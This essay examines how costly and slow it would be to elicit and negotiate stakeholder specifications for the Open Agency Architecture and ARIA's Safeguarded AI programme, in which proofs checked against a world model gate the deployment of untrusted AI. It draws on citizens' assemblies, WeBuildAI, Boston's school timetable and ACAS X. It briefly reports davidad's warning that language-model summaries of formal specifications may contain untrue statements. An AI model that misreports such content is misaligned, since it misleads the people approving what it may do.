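# The cost and delay of eliciting and negotiating stakeholder specifications in the Open Agency Architecture

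## What the Open Agency Architecture asks stakeholders to do

The Open Agency Architecture is a proposal for using very capable AI systems without having to trust them. The software engineer David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, published it as a forum post in December 2022. He later built a £59 million research programme on it, called Safeguarded AI, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds ambitious research.

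People first build a *world model*, a mathematical description of the setting in which an AI system will work. They also write a *specification*, a formal statement of what the system must achieve and avoid, with limits on probabilities. AI then trains a controller and searches for a proof that it meets the specification in that world model. A small program, simple enough for humans to understand completely, checks the proof, and if the proof is valid, the controller may run. Nobody has to understand how the controller works internally, but the proof is useful only to the extent that the model matches the world and the specification matches what people want.

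Somebody therefore has to find out what stakeholders want, in enough detail to write it into a specification. This is called *elicitation*. A *stakeholder* here is a person or body that is affected by a deployment or responsible for it, and whose preferences count. A *deployment* is one verified AI system used in one setting, such as a controller for one electricity grid.

"Enough detail" is a demanding standard. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, gives a two-line sample specification. In words, the probability that someone comes to harm with the AI in control, but would not have if the AI had done nothing, must stay below one in ten thousand. Before anyone can use this specification, they must settle several questions whose answers mathematics can state precisely but can't supply: who counts as someone, what counts as harm, whether "the AI does nothing"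 is a sensible comparison for a grid that somebody has to run anyway, and why the threshold should be one in ten thousand.

### The 2022 sketch, in order

davidad's original post, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, describes deploying a single system that would plan at the scale of the planet. It would help humanity "ethically end the acute risk period", roughly the years in which somebody could build an AI that causes a global catastrophe. The coalition that launched the system might let it run for decades. Five of the architecture's ten components deal directly with stakeholders' wishes.

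The work starts with an agenda-setting system, which helps "the human representatives" agree on the principles and outcomes they are willing to negotiate about. This assumes that somebody has already picked the representatives. In *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explainer that davidad proofread, Kolly and Segerie write that the agenda also sets the order of work, so that everyone knows which physical phenomenon to model and which moral requirement to formalise next.

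"Elicitors" are AI services that help people express their wishes in the formal language of the world model. Some work adversarially, generating imagined futures that satisfy everything the stakeholders have written down so far but that the stakeholders would hate. Each such future exposes a gap in the specification, which the stakeholders then have to fill. This is a sound way to test a specification, but it makes elicitation a loop with no obvious end, and the 2022 post gives no rule for when to stop.

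To keep these drafts in order, davidad added version control for preferences, a system that records every edit to a shared body of work and lets people combine or undo edits. He wanted one such system for the world model, to track which stakeholders had reviewed which part, where they defer to one another and where they agree to disagree. A second system would do the same for preferences. A preference about "blackouts" depends on how the world model defines a blackout, so when modellers change that part of the model, someone must rewrite the preference to fit (programmers call this "rebasing"). Stakeholders who finished their work in spring may therefore have to revisit it in autumn because an engineer improved a model. Stakeholders also review the world model itself, and davidad later wrote that they might bring differing world models of their own.

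Once the preferences are recorded, training produces many candidate policies that balance them differently. A bargaining solver calculates what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and picks a *Pareto-optimal* one, meaning that no other policy would make one stakeholder better off without making another worse off. A policy that gives nearly everything to one stakeholder can meet this condition, so bargaining rules usually also consider the *disagreement point*, which is what each stakeholder gets if they reach no agreement. The post does not specify which rule to use, and it allows for a lottery between policies using random numbers from a public source that anyone can verify.

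In the last step, stakeholders review reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, then decide whether the bargain is ready to deploy. They decide by weighted majority vote, or by any other procedure that a weighted majority prefers to voting. A stakeholder's weight can therefore affect both the bargain and the vote. davidad did not assign weights for either, and he did not estimate the hours or cost of any of the five steps.

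### The objection of 2023, and davidad's replies

Kolly and Segerie liked the plan but listed serious doubts about it, two of which concern stakeholders. One was a high "alignment tax", the extra money and time needed to build an AI system safely. They expected that the major AI companies would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year. The other doubt was that the plan relies on a political bargain to give an AI the right goals, where other plans rely on a technical solution. They suggested that the stakeholders could be countries, religions, ethnicities, companies, generations, and even people not yet born. They also asked how anyone would represent these groups, how to weight them, and how to work out what each would gain or lose in each scenario.

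Kolly and Segerie's doubt about the tax concerns training and simulation. The cost of negotiating falls under their second doubt, where they called the process "politically challenging and complex" without elaborating. Nobody in the exchange estimated that cost.

davidad had already answered a close relative of the second doubt in the discussion under his own post. The complaint there was that people carry no formal specification around in their heads, that specifications of what we want tend to be large, and that humans judge formal statements badly even at a few hundred lines. His main reply was to ask for less. The system does not need the whole of human values. It needs a conservative property that keeps the worst outcomes unlikely and guarantees a minimum of good ones, for example that everyone keeps access to resources sufficient for at least their previous standard of living. He compared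 this to law, which over the centuries has drawn formal lines around things that are definitely bad. Kolly and Segerie pass on another of his comparisons: you can protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, and you need no understanding of music to do it.

This is a good reply for the original purpose, because people who disagree about nearly everything can agree that they'd rather not die, and a short list of prohibitions needs much less elicitation than a theory of the good life. The reply is weaker over long periods. According to Kolly and Segerie, davidad was optimistic that coarse constraints would keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody found a better solution. Kolly and Segerie thought it risky to rely on a partial list for decades, the period his own post had suggested.

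He offered three further replies about the size of specifications. One was that they may turn out much shorter than people fear. If the world falls into "natural abstractions", concepts that very different minds would all arrive at, then the best formal statements "could be shockingly compact", and stakeholders would have far less to read. Another was that humans evidently can check very large formal texts, since Google's codebase, he wrote, runs to several billion lines and at least three people have reviewed every one of them. But Google's reviewers are paid to read code and share an employer, unlike the members of a residents' association or a hospital trust. Three readers for every line is also a lot of labour, so the example supports the claim that review is possible but not that it would be inexpensive.

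His third reply was that AI assistants could help, but he warned that reading a language model's summary cannot replace understanding the formal text, because models often say untrue things. He was writing about the models of 2022. AI assistants have improved greatly since then, but the caution still applies to anyone who signs a specification based on a summary.

In an annex to the 2023 explainer, davidad answered the political objection by arguing that the bargain is part of the scheme's appeal. He said leaders will more readily join a coalition than race against it if they can see how it will govern the result to everyone's benefit, and that the scheme lets regulators talk about fairness as well as safety. But he conceded most of what Kolly and Segerie had asked by adding that someone must still say "something substantive" about who gets high bargaining power, and he mentioned citizens'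 assemblies and elected representatives as candidates.

### From one worldwide deployment to many smaller ones

Within a month, in May 2023, Turan, Collins and colleagues, including davidad, made the first retreat from the planetary version. They admitted that the architecture might carry a significant alignment tax. They thought the slowness would be welcome if every major lab committed to the architecture, but that otherwise some labs would find the burden too heavy and take a riskier approach. They therefore proposed starting with small applications that institutions could use soon, such as funding decisions, participatory budgeting and energy allocation. They sketched a way to turn each participant's concerns into weighted numerical features and a way to bargain over the results automatically. Davidad had written code for the bargaining that handled two parties.

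The 2024 thesis made this the official plan. In it, Dalrymple (davidad) writes of specifications "for a given application", and his candidate applications include balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, designing clinical trials and allocating mobile phone frequencies. A "gatekeeper", his name for the world model, specification and proof checker together, would safeguard each application. In March 2024 he marked his old post as largely outdated and referred readers to the thesis, though he still considers Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture.

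One part of the programme was to build the software through which stakeholders state their goals. Another part, the "sociotechnical gate", was to develop the procedures by which diverse groups deliberate about specifications and acceptable risks, to propose bargaining solutions, and to make "go/no-go decisions about any new deployment, release, or publication". Dalrymple wanted the gate because a recipe for AI systems that provably obey arbitrary specifications is dangerous if the people whom a specification affects had no say in it.

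The move to separate domains makes each negotiation smaller. A grid controller involves a network operator, generators, a regulator, large industrial users and households, who are far easier to gather than humanity and its descendants. But every deployment now needs its own negotiation, whereas planetary agreement had to be reached only once. The thesis does not work out how this changes the total cost and delay. One of the largest unknowns is how much of one specification a team can reuse in the next.

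The move also weakens davidad's best reply. "Keep the worst outcomes unlikely" may be nearly enough for a system whose purpose is to prevent catastrophe, but a grid controller has to be useful every day. Somebody must decide how much to spend on reserve power, and which district loses power first when there isn't enough. People who all agree about catastrophe disagree about these questions. But a mature industry has often answered some of them already, in technical standards and operating licences, so the stakeholders don't have to start from nothing.

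### What changed in 2025 and 2026

ARIA changed the direction of its Safeguarded AI work on 28 November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he had expected, so a special team to train models for the gatekeeper no longer seemed worth funding. ARIA stopped the competition for that funding shortly before applications closed. It kept the mathematical toolkit and widened its scope. The leading demonstration davidad now had in mind was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between pieces of critical infrastructure.

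ARIA then also dropped its planned call for applications that control physical systems and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page as of late November 2026. Buyers of a firewall want roughly the same thing from it, so a programme can fully succeed at proving firewalls correct and still produce very little evidence about how long a grid's operator, regulator and customers take to agree on a specification.

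Nora Ammann, who took over from davidad as programme director, rewrote the *Safeguarded AI* thesis in May 2026. She keeps the stakeholder work and places it under "sociotechnical integration". She asks how to ensure that choices about acceptable risk are legitimate to the people they affect, and remains interested in deliberation and quantitative bargaining, including when people's preferences are only partly known. She now treats these as open research questions. The passage no longer includes the go/no-go decision on each deployment. She still expects the programme to move on to energy, transport and other physical systems as the tools mature, although it is due to end in late 2027.

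The 2024 thesis expressed hope for a worldwide scientific consensus that powerful AI should run only inside gatekeepers, and based its case on a small game-theoretic model of how much economic value would remain despite the delay. In a second, more fundamental revision, Ammann now judges timely international consensus less likely and aims instead to make society more resilient. Under such a consensus, every developer would have faced the same negotiations, so none would have been put at a disadvantage. Without it, any overhead from elicitation is a commercial handicap, because verified systems that need stakeholders' agreement must compete with unverified systems whose developers don't seek it.

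### The money for this work, and what it has produced

ARIA has funded research on how to do all this. In October 2024 its *Safeguarded AI* (2024) call for sociotechnical projects offered £3.4 million to two to six teams, for up to 18 months from March 2025. It promised another £1 million for a second phase on evaluating the societal impacts of the finished systems, with a call due around late 2026. The two sums are about 7 per cent of the programme's £59 million. The first phase's 18 months ended in September 2026, and the programme page from late November does not yet mention the second call.

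ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists six teams that won funding. Two of their projects directly address specifications and stakeholders. Markus Brill's is on aggregating people's safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya's is on specifications produced through public deliberation. The others work on related topics such as AI that follows the law, the governance of AI companies, and ways to verify a system without exposing private data.

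None of them has reported putting a bargained specification into use. The most recent work from Brill's team is theoretical, with experiments. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies which options a society should consent to when each person has stated how much they value every option and which ones they find acceptable. The rule it seeks would reject an option when too few people accept it, when it disproportionately disadvantages a minority, or when a clearly better one is available. Its examples include the actions an automated energy grid may take without asking a human, which is the sort of decision a specification has to contain. The paper tests its rules on five datasets from elections, ethical evaluations of AI and moral dilemmas, but nobody was bound by the results.

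The applications side of the programme came closest to doing fieldwork. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built mathematical models of the processes and looked for the most promising places to use AI. This was a serious effort to learn what the industry needs, but it is still several steps short of a specification that manufacturers, hospitals and regulators have negotiated and approved.

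This thin record fits the terms of the call. ARIA said it would judge the projects by whether they shape the design of future systems, through mathematical theories, algorithms, decision procedures that an organisation could legally adopt, or philosophical insights. It did not ask for a completed agreement. The £3.4 million therefore paid for research into methods, and dividing it by six would not give the cost of an elicitation. *The Missing Layer*, a July 2026 essay on the tools for overseeing AI, finds the same gap and concludes that turning human intent into statements a machine can check has not yet become a recognisable engineering discipline.

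A co-writer of the 2023 explainer said about two years later that his chief worry about the agenda was its complete lack of prototypes. Another reviewer doubted that the tax would be politically acceptable even if all the technical parts worked. Because there is no finished case to measure, an estimate of the stakeholder effort has to draw on fields that have done similar work. The closest is *requirements engineering*, the branch of engineering that finds, negotiates, records and maintains what a system must do. The other is public participation in planning and regulation.

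### Direct cost, elapsed time and cost of delay

"Expensive and time-consuming" was Kolly and Segerie's phrase for the tax, and it covers quantities that behave quite differently.

The *direct cost* of an agreement is the money and working hours spent on elicitation, negotiation and approval, including stakeholders' own hours, even if unpaid. *Elapsed time* is the calendar time from first contact with a stakeholder to permission to deploy. The two can differ widely. For example, a panel of ten that meets one afternoon a month for a year uses perhaps sixty working days in total, but takes twelve months.

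The *cost of delay* is the benefit forgone because the system starts work later. Unlike the other two, it depends on what the system is worth. Dalrymple looked for application areas with benefits in the hundreds of millions of pounds a year. At the low end of that range, a controller worth £120 million a year would forgo about £10 million for each month of delay. Spending that much on elicitation would take a very large number of facilitators and interviewers. The developer and the participants bear the direct cost, while the cost of delay falls on the people who would have had cheaper electricity or received a drug sooner.

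Stakeholder work delays the project only when everything else is ready before it. If engineers need two years to build the world model and find the proof, eighteen months of stakeholder meetings during that time may cause no delay. The architecture allows only some of this overlap. Stakeholders can argue about priorities from the first day, but their formal preferences use the world model's terms, so they can't write them until the model is available and have to update them when it changes. The final vote can't begin until there is a policy to vote on.

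## Choosing the stakeholders and deciding how much each counts

Before eliciting preferences, the team behind a deployment has to decide whose preferences to collect. This means listing the people the system will affect, choosing who represents each group, giving each group a weight, and bringing the representatives together. davidad's 2022 sketch starts after these steps, with the representatives already chosen.

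For a grid controller, the first few stakeholders are easy to name, but a complete list is hard to make. The companies and the regulator have staff whose job includes this kind of negotiation. Households number in the millions, so someone has to speak for them. Households also differ in what they stand to lose, since a blackout is a nuisance for most people but an emergency for someone on a home ventilator.

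Consulting only the operator and the regulator is quickest, because they understand the grid, are legally responsible for it, and already meet. Adding organised interest groups costs a little more. A consumer charity or a trade union already has an office and usually a position, so nobody has to recruit it, though it may need some weeks to consult its members. But this still leaves out people who have no organisation. The main advantage of randomly selected citizens is that they owe nothing to any organisation, but they are slow and expensive to gather, and most start out knowing very little about electricity.

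The extra money mostly goes towards getting the people who lose to accept the decision, which political scientists call *losers' consent*. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) summarises research finding that whether people accept a decision that goes against them depends less on the outcome alone than on whether they think the procedure was fair. A specification that sets which district loses power first will have losers, and they have little reason to accept it if only the operator and the regulator wrote it. A firewall creates far fewer losers, so its operators could probably write the specification by themselves. Any grid deployment needs the operator and the regulator, because nobody else can say what the grid can handle, so the choice is how many other stakeholders to add.

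### What citizens' assemblies cost

The organisers of a *citizens' assembly* pick members of the public at random, usually pay them, and have them spend several days learning about and discussing a question before recommending a policy. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav et al., 2025) describes the usual selection process. The organisers send out thousands of invitations, then draw a panel at random from the people who accept, subject to quotas that make the panel resemble the population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and political opinion. A panel of 100 for Wisconsin, for example, might need 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters.

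Quotas still involve a decision about weights, even though every member counts the same. Whoever picks the quota categories decides which differences between people matter, and the usual categories would not guarantee a seat to anyone on a ventilator. A group that makes up one per cent of the population also gets about one seat in a hundred, however much it stands to lose.

Panels also tend to become less balanced before the first meeting. In data from 25 American and Canadian assemblies, Assos and colleagues found that young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education were disproportionately likely to drop out. Some organisers therefore draw a complete second panel and pay its members to attend the first day in case they are needed as replacements.

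The broadest figures on cost come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which collected 289 deliberative processes from 1986 to October 2019. In *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, Česnulaitytė gives average costs based on 72 of them. The most common model, the citizens' jury, brings together about 34 people and cost €66,579 on average. A full citizens' assembly, in which 90 members meet for 18.8 days over 47 weeks, cost €1.82 million. Česnulaitytė counts only six of these assemblies, in Canada and Ireland.

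Climate Assembly UK, which MPs convened in 2020 to debate how the country should respond to climate change, falls between the two. Its 108 members met for three weekends in Birmingham and, once the pandemic began, three more online. The assembly lists £520,000 in funding: £120,000 from the House of Commons and £200,000 from each of two foundations. According to Sustain's *New Citizens' Assembly to discuss climate crisis* (2019), the organisers contacted 30,000 people to fill 110 places, or more than 270 for each place.

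| | Citizens' jury (OECD average) | Citizens' assembly (OECD average) | Climate Assembly UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 90 | 108 |
| Meeting days | 4.1 | 18.8 | up to 12 |
| First to last meeting | 5 weeks | 47 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Total cost | €66,579 | €1.82 million | £520,000 |
| Cost per participant | about €1,960 | about €20,250 | about £4,810 |
| Cost per participant-hour | about €68 | about €154 | at least £57 |

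The hourly figures assume a seven-hour day. The figures in the two OECD columns are reliable only to an order of magnitude, because each is one average divided by another, and the two averages may not cover exactly the same events.

Travel and accommodation probably explain part of the gap. Česnulaitytė points out that local events save on both, whereas a national assembly has to pay for them at every in-person meeting. The other large costs are the invitations and the draw, payments to members and alternates, and the facilitators and expert speakers. *How much does a citizens’ assembly cost?*, a guide from the UK public participation charity Involve, gives a range of £150,000 to £750,000, depending on the size of the group, the hours of deliberation and how much of the work happens in person.

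Preparation adds to the elapsed time. Among the OECD's cases with a known preparation period, Chwalisz found that 48 per cent needed at least 12 weeks before the first meeting, and 98 per cent needed at least five. With 12 weeks of preparation, an average jury takes about four months and an average assembly more than a year. The direct cost of a jury equals about four hours of benefit from a controller worth £120 million a year. If the jury held up the launch for all four months, the delay would cost about £40 million, which is a strong reason to convene the jury while the engineers are still building the world model.

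### Stakeholders who weighted one another's votes

A citizens' assembly normally ends with written recommendations, which someone else has to turn into a rule a machine can follow. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had the stakeholders build the rule themselves. Dalrymple's programme cited the work in its 2024 call for proposals as an example of the tools it wanted for representative input.

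The setting was 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh that collects surplus food from shops and canteens. Its dispatchers choose which organisation receives each donation, and volunteers drive it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often chose whichever recipient was convenient, so a fifth of the recipients got 70 per cent of the food. The charity wanted an algorithm that would spread donations more fairly. Because a fairer spread could mean longer drives, the researchers asked the stakeholders to settle that trade-off.

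Lee and colleagues recruited 23 participants: the three staff members who oversaw matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers, counting a couple who took part together as one. Apart from the three staff members, participants came from the charity's email list and had volunteered to take part. All but one were white, and of the 16 who answered questions about their background, 14 had a degree. Nobody who ate the food took part, so staff at food pantries and shelters spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally don't know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons.

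In an hour-long first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in factors such as travel time, the poverty rate of the neighbourhood and the number of weeks since their last donation. Software then estimated the weights βᵢ that participant *i* gave to these factors. The value of a possible match with features *x* is the weighted sum βᵢ·*x*. In another hour-long session, participants wrote their own scoring rule by hand. They later compared the two models on 50 new questions and chose the one that represented them better. Ten of the 15 who got that far chose the software's model. In a last session, they saw the combined algorithm at work. The whole process took a year, and the other eight participants left early because their schedules or jobs changed.

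For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the organisations that could receive it, and a *Borda count* combines the rankings. If there are *m* organisations, the one in position *k* of a ranking gets *m* − *k* points, so with 100 organisations a first place earns 99 points and a last place earns none. The organisation with the most points in total goes at the top of the list.

Participants also had to decide how much each group's rankings should count, and all but one thought this should depend on the group's role. *WeBuildAI* reports that, on average, they gave 46 per cent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Nearly everyone, including the donors, put donors last or joint last, because donors' involvement ends once the food leaves the building. The researchers divided each group's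 share equally among its members, so each staff member had about 15 per cent of the votes, each recipient or volunteer about 3 per cent, and each donor less than 2 per cent.

This is a workable answer to the question that davidad left open, and it also prevents a group from gaining influence by sending more people. But someone still has to decide whose opinions about the weights count. The researchers took a plain average of those opinions, which left the decision to the people who had volunteered and stayed long enough to be asked. These participants also liked the charity and largely shared its aims. Generators and households bargaining over the price of reserve power would be less likely to give each other votes.

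The researchers tested the rule on 1,760 past donations. The half of the recipient organisations that received the least got about 20 per cent of the donations, up from 5 per cent under the dispatchers. Inequality fell from 68 to 42 on the Gini index, where 0 means that every organisation gets the same and 100 means that one gets everything. More food went to poorer neighbourhoods. The median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5, so the fear that fairness would mean longer drives was wrong, at least in this simulation.

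At $10 an hour, participants' time probably cost between $1,000 and $1,500 in total. The researchers' time cost far more, since the paper has eleven authors and the team ran individual sessions and interviews, transcribed them and met weekly to discuss them. Much of that work was research that an ordinary deployment could skip, but somebody would still have to build the tools and sit with each participant for four or five hours.

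That effort corrected the staff's mistaken assumption that volunteers would care most about short drives. The staff's own models gave travel time heavy weight, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and some gave the recipients' needs as much weight as the drive. One staff member concluded that she had probably been hearing only from the people who complained. The staff also discovered that they disagreed about whether large or mid-sized organisations should come first. If the staff had written the rule by themselves, they would have built in their false belief about the volunteers.

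The algorithm only proposes twelve organisations, and a dispatcher makes the final choice, a safeguard that a verified controller may lack. Almost all the participants welcomed this. One staff member said that a computer will never know that somebody at one of the recipient organisations loves peaches and bakes pies with them. When a system acts without a dispatcher, its stakeholders have to think of such details in advance, which takes more of their time than this rule did.

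Leaving out the clients caused no measured problems for the project. They may have been content with the result, but they also had no practical way to object. Records of the problems caused by exclusion will mostly cover people who, like Boston's parents, were able to make trouble.

### The Boston school timetable

In 2017 Boston's public school district had a team from MIT redesign its bus routes and then its school start times. If schools start at different times, one bus can serve several of them in a morning, so the timetable largely determines the number of buses. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* (Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues, 2020) estimates that new start times would save $12 million a year, on top of what the new routes saved. Other estimates were $15 million and $18 million. Teenagers would also have slept longer, since the share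 of high school students starting before 8 a.m. would have fallen from 74 per cent to 6 per cent.

Boston Public Schools consulted many people about changing its school start times. *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a slide deck for the school committee, lists survey answers from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff, 1,660 comments through an online form, more than 300 people at 17 events, and more than 100 students. A 22-member working group included the president of the teachers' union, several head teachers, parents and three high school students. The slides count about 20,000 people as "engaged", but roughly half of that total is website views.

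The survey asked how people felt about each start time from 7:00 to 9:30, on a scale from 1 ("strongly dislike") to 7 ("strongly like"). The answers showed no consensus. At one large elementary school, every time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2018), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, calculated that one extra point of community satisfaction could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. The district therefore gave up on individual preferences and looked for shared aims. It found four, all of which it planned to achieve equitably: later starts for high schools, fewer elementary schools finishing after 4 p.m., priority for schools with high special education needs, and putting the money saved on transport into classrooms. In December 2017 the school committee unanimously adopted a policy that future timetables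 should optimise these criteria.

In Open Agency Architecture terms, Boston had elicited preferences, turned them into a specification and obtained formal approval for it. The algorithm then produced a timetable that did well on every criterion, but the public rejected it within about two weeks.

Boston families saw the new school start times in early December. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) gives the example of a three-year-old whose school would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. About 85 per cent of schools had a new start time, with a median change of one hour, and some moved from 9:30 to 7:15. In The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), the law professor Ellen Goodman reports that more than 8,000 people signed a petition, about 80 testified against the plan, and five city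 councillors asked for a delay. On 22 December the superintendent shelved the plan, writing that the changes had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", as GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) reported. The district kept the new bus routes, which save $3 million to $5 million a year, but never introduced the new start times, according to K-12 Dive.

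A larger survey would not have prevented this. The district asked about start times one by one, and none of the four aims limited how much a new timetable could change a family's existing one. Parents who said they liked 8:00 had not said whether they could cope with a change of more than two hours, or with children at three schools on three bus schedules. Families in that last position were barely a group until a timetable created the clash. So a team can't finish its list of stakeholders until it has a draft policy, and it has to budget for revisiting the list afterwards. davidad's adversarial elicitors are designed to catch this kind of omission.

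Boston also shows that acting on a group's behalf without asking it can do little to help. Schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates to the survey, so a plain count of answers would have favoured richer families. The district corrected for this with its equity aim, which the timetable achieved. About 54 per cent of students in each major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m., whereas previously only 39 per cent of white students, the best-served group, had started then. The MIT team noticed that most of the protesters came from wealthier neighbourhoods. But the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and a civil rights lawyers' group also opposed the plan, because poorer households have less flexibility and would find it harder to adjust. Officials had worked out what start times these families should want but had overlooked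 how hard the change would be for them.

The $12 million a year comes to $1 million for each month without the new timetable, so an assembly at the OECD's average price would have paid for itself in about two months if it had saved the plan. A much smaller exercise might also have found the problem, since a few dozen families with children at several schools could probably have spotted it in an evening from a draft timetable. It is less certain that anyone could then have fixed it. Goodman thinks that families might have chosen more stability and less equity if they had worked with early versions of the model, but she also allows that too many of them might have rejected the change however the district explained it. A gentler timetable would probably have saved less money as well. The $12 million is therefore an upper limit on what Boston lost each year by showing families the result so late.

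## Eliciting preferences and writing them as formal specifications

People answering a questionnaire like Boston's can weigh the items on a list but can't add new ones, so elicitation begins with open conversation. In interviews and workshops, facilitators (or AI interviewers) ask people what happens now, what has gone wrong before and what they would refuse to accept. This produces a list of *criteria*, which for a grid controller might include hours of blackout, household bills, emissions, the notice people get before a power cut, and the safety of people on home ventilators.

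Stakeholders then compare outcomes that differ on these criteria, which shows how much of one thing they would give up for more of another. An analyst uses their answers to fit a *value function*, which is a formula that scores every possible outcome. A score cannot be proved, because a proof needs a claim that is either true or false. The last step is therefore to turn the stakeholders' wishes into a specification made of such claims, for example "the chance of a blackout longer than four hours stays below one in a thousand".

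### Counting the questions

The simplest method is to ask about every pair of criteria. With *m* criteria there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 criteria require 45 questions per person, or 900 answers from 20 people. Doubling the list to 20 criteria raises the number of questions per person to 190, more than four times as many.

People can answer these questions fairly quickly. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and the typical answer took five to seven seconds. At ten seconds each, 900 answers take two and a half hours in total, or less than eight minutes per person. Questions about reserve power need more thought, but at two minutes each the total is still 30 hours. Finding the 20 people, interviewing them and explaining the grid will usually take more time.

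The bigger problem is that a question comparing bare criteria, such as "Do blackouts matter more than bills?", has no sensible answer until somebody specifies how many hours and how many pounds. It is better to ask people to compare two complete outcomes, such as two hours of blackout a year with a £900 bill, or half an hour with a £930 bill. But there are far too many pairs of complete outcomes to ask about. In one of Boerstler's studies, describing each patient with five facts produced 5.76 million possible comparisons.

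The analyst therefore asks about a small sample and fits a formula that predicts the rest. The usual formula is a weighted sum, as in the Pittsburgh food charity's software: V(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ, where *x*₁ might be hours of blackout. Only the ratios between weights affect which outcome scores highest, so with 10 criteria the analyst has nine numbers to learn.

A weighted sum also assumes that the fifth hour of a blackout is as bad as the first. For somebody whose ventilator has a four-hour battery, the fifth hour is far worse. An analyst would learn this from a good interview and could then add a separate criterion for blackouts longer than four hours. No number of comparisons between outcomes would reveal it if the descriptions left out how long each blackout lasted.

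### Choosing the next question

*Adaptive elicitation* reduces the number of questions by using each answer to choose the next one. Suppose a household would pay between nothing and £64 a year to avoid an hour of blackout. Asking whether it would pay £32 halves the range, whatever the answer. Three answers narrow the range to £8, and six narrow it to £1. Learning nine trade-offs with three answers each takes 27 questions per person instead of 45, and gives the results in pounds.

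Halving works only if people never contradict themselves. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software* (Lepird, 2015) presents a method that better tolerates contradictions. Lepird developed it for use with aviation experts, with guidance from Michael Owen and Mykel Kochenderfer.

1. Start with a probability distribution over the possible weights, centred on the designers' best guess.
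2. Show the expert two designs, *x* and *y*. The expert prefers one of them or is indifferent.
3. Update the distribution by Bayes' rule. Lepird assumes that a person's weights wobble around an average μ, so that the probability of choosing *x* is Φ(μ·(*x* − *y*)/*s*). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *s* is the size of the wobble. The probability is close to 1 when *x* is clearly better and close to one half when the choice is a toss-up, so a surprising answer shifts the weights without ruling anything out.
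4. For each pair of designs that could come next, calculate how much uncertainty about the weights would remain, on average, after the answer. Show the expert the pair that would leave the least.
5. Repeat until another answer is worth less than it costs.

The last step needs a price for an answer. Decision theorists use the *value of information*:

value of a question = Σₐ P(*a*) · max_d E[V(*d*) | *a*] − max_d E[V(*d*)]

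The sum is over the possible answers *a*, and each maximum is over the available designs *d*. The result is the expected score of the best design after the answer is known, minus the expected score of the best design now. If the same design would score highest whatever the person said, the question is worth nothing. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the answer would switch the choice to a policy worth £100,000 more, the question is worth £1,000, which justifies an hour of an expert's time but not another two-day workshop.

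Lepird could not calculate this for aircraft because it would have required evaluating every possible design. His fourth step reduces uncertainty about the weights instead, which is easier, but someone must then judge when to stop. A more ambitious approach plans the whole sequence of questions in advance. According to Lepird, one such system needed more than seven hours of computing to prepare for a choice among seven items, and it still sometimes got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

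In simulations with three weights and 100 random designs, his method came closer to the true weights than random questions did. It still worked when the simulated expert made mistakes, whereas an older method based on linear programming did little better than guessing in that case.

Fairly rough weights may be good enough. Lepird treats the weights as a vector and measures their error as the angle θ between the fitted and true vectors. If the possible designs form a sphere, using the wrong weights loses a fraction 1 − cos θ of the achievable value. An error of 30 degrees loses 13 per cent, but an error of 10 degrees loses only 1.5 per cent. So the early answers provide most of the benefit, and a team that keeps asking questions to perfect the weights is probably wasting its stakeholders' time.

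### ACAS X, the closest precedent

Large airliners carry TCAS as a last defence against mid-air collisions. It warns pilots about nearby aircraft and, if necessary, tells them to climb or descend. TCAS follows a large set of hand-written rules, and nobody can foresee every encounter the rules must handle. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave contradictory instructions.

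The designers of its successor, ACAS X, replaced the rules with a probabilistic model and a cost function. Lepird describes the model's situations by five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the advice the pilot already has, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The model gives the probability of each next situation for each possible instruction. The cost function assigns a large penalty to a near-collision, a small one to every alert, and an especially harsh one to reversing earlier advice, because pilots lose faith in a system that issues a climb instruction five seconds after an instruction to descend. Dozens of other rewards and penalties cover particular cases. A computer then finds a policy that keeps the expected total penalty low.

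This is close to what the Open Agency Architecture proposes, with the penalties serving as much of the specification. It also shows why people can't simply write down what they want. Nobody can tell from a penalty how the aircraft will behave, and simulating one set of penalties took about 20 minutes on 512 powerful computers.

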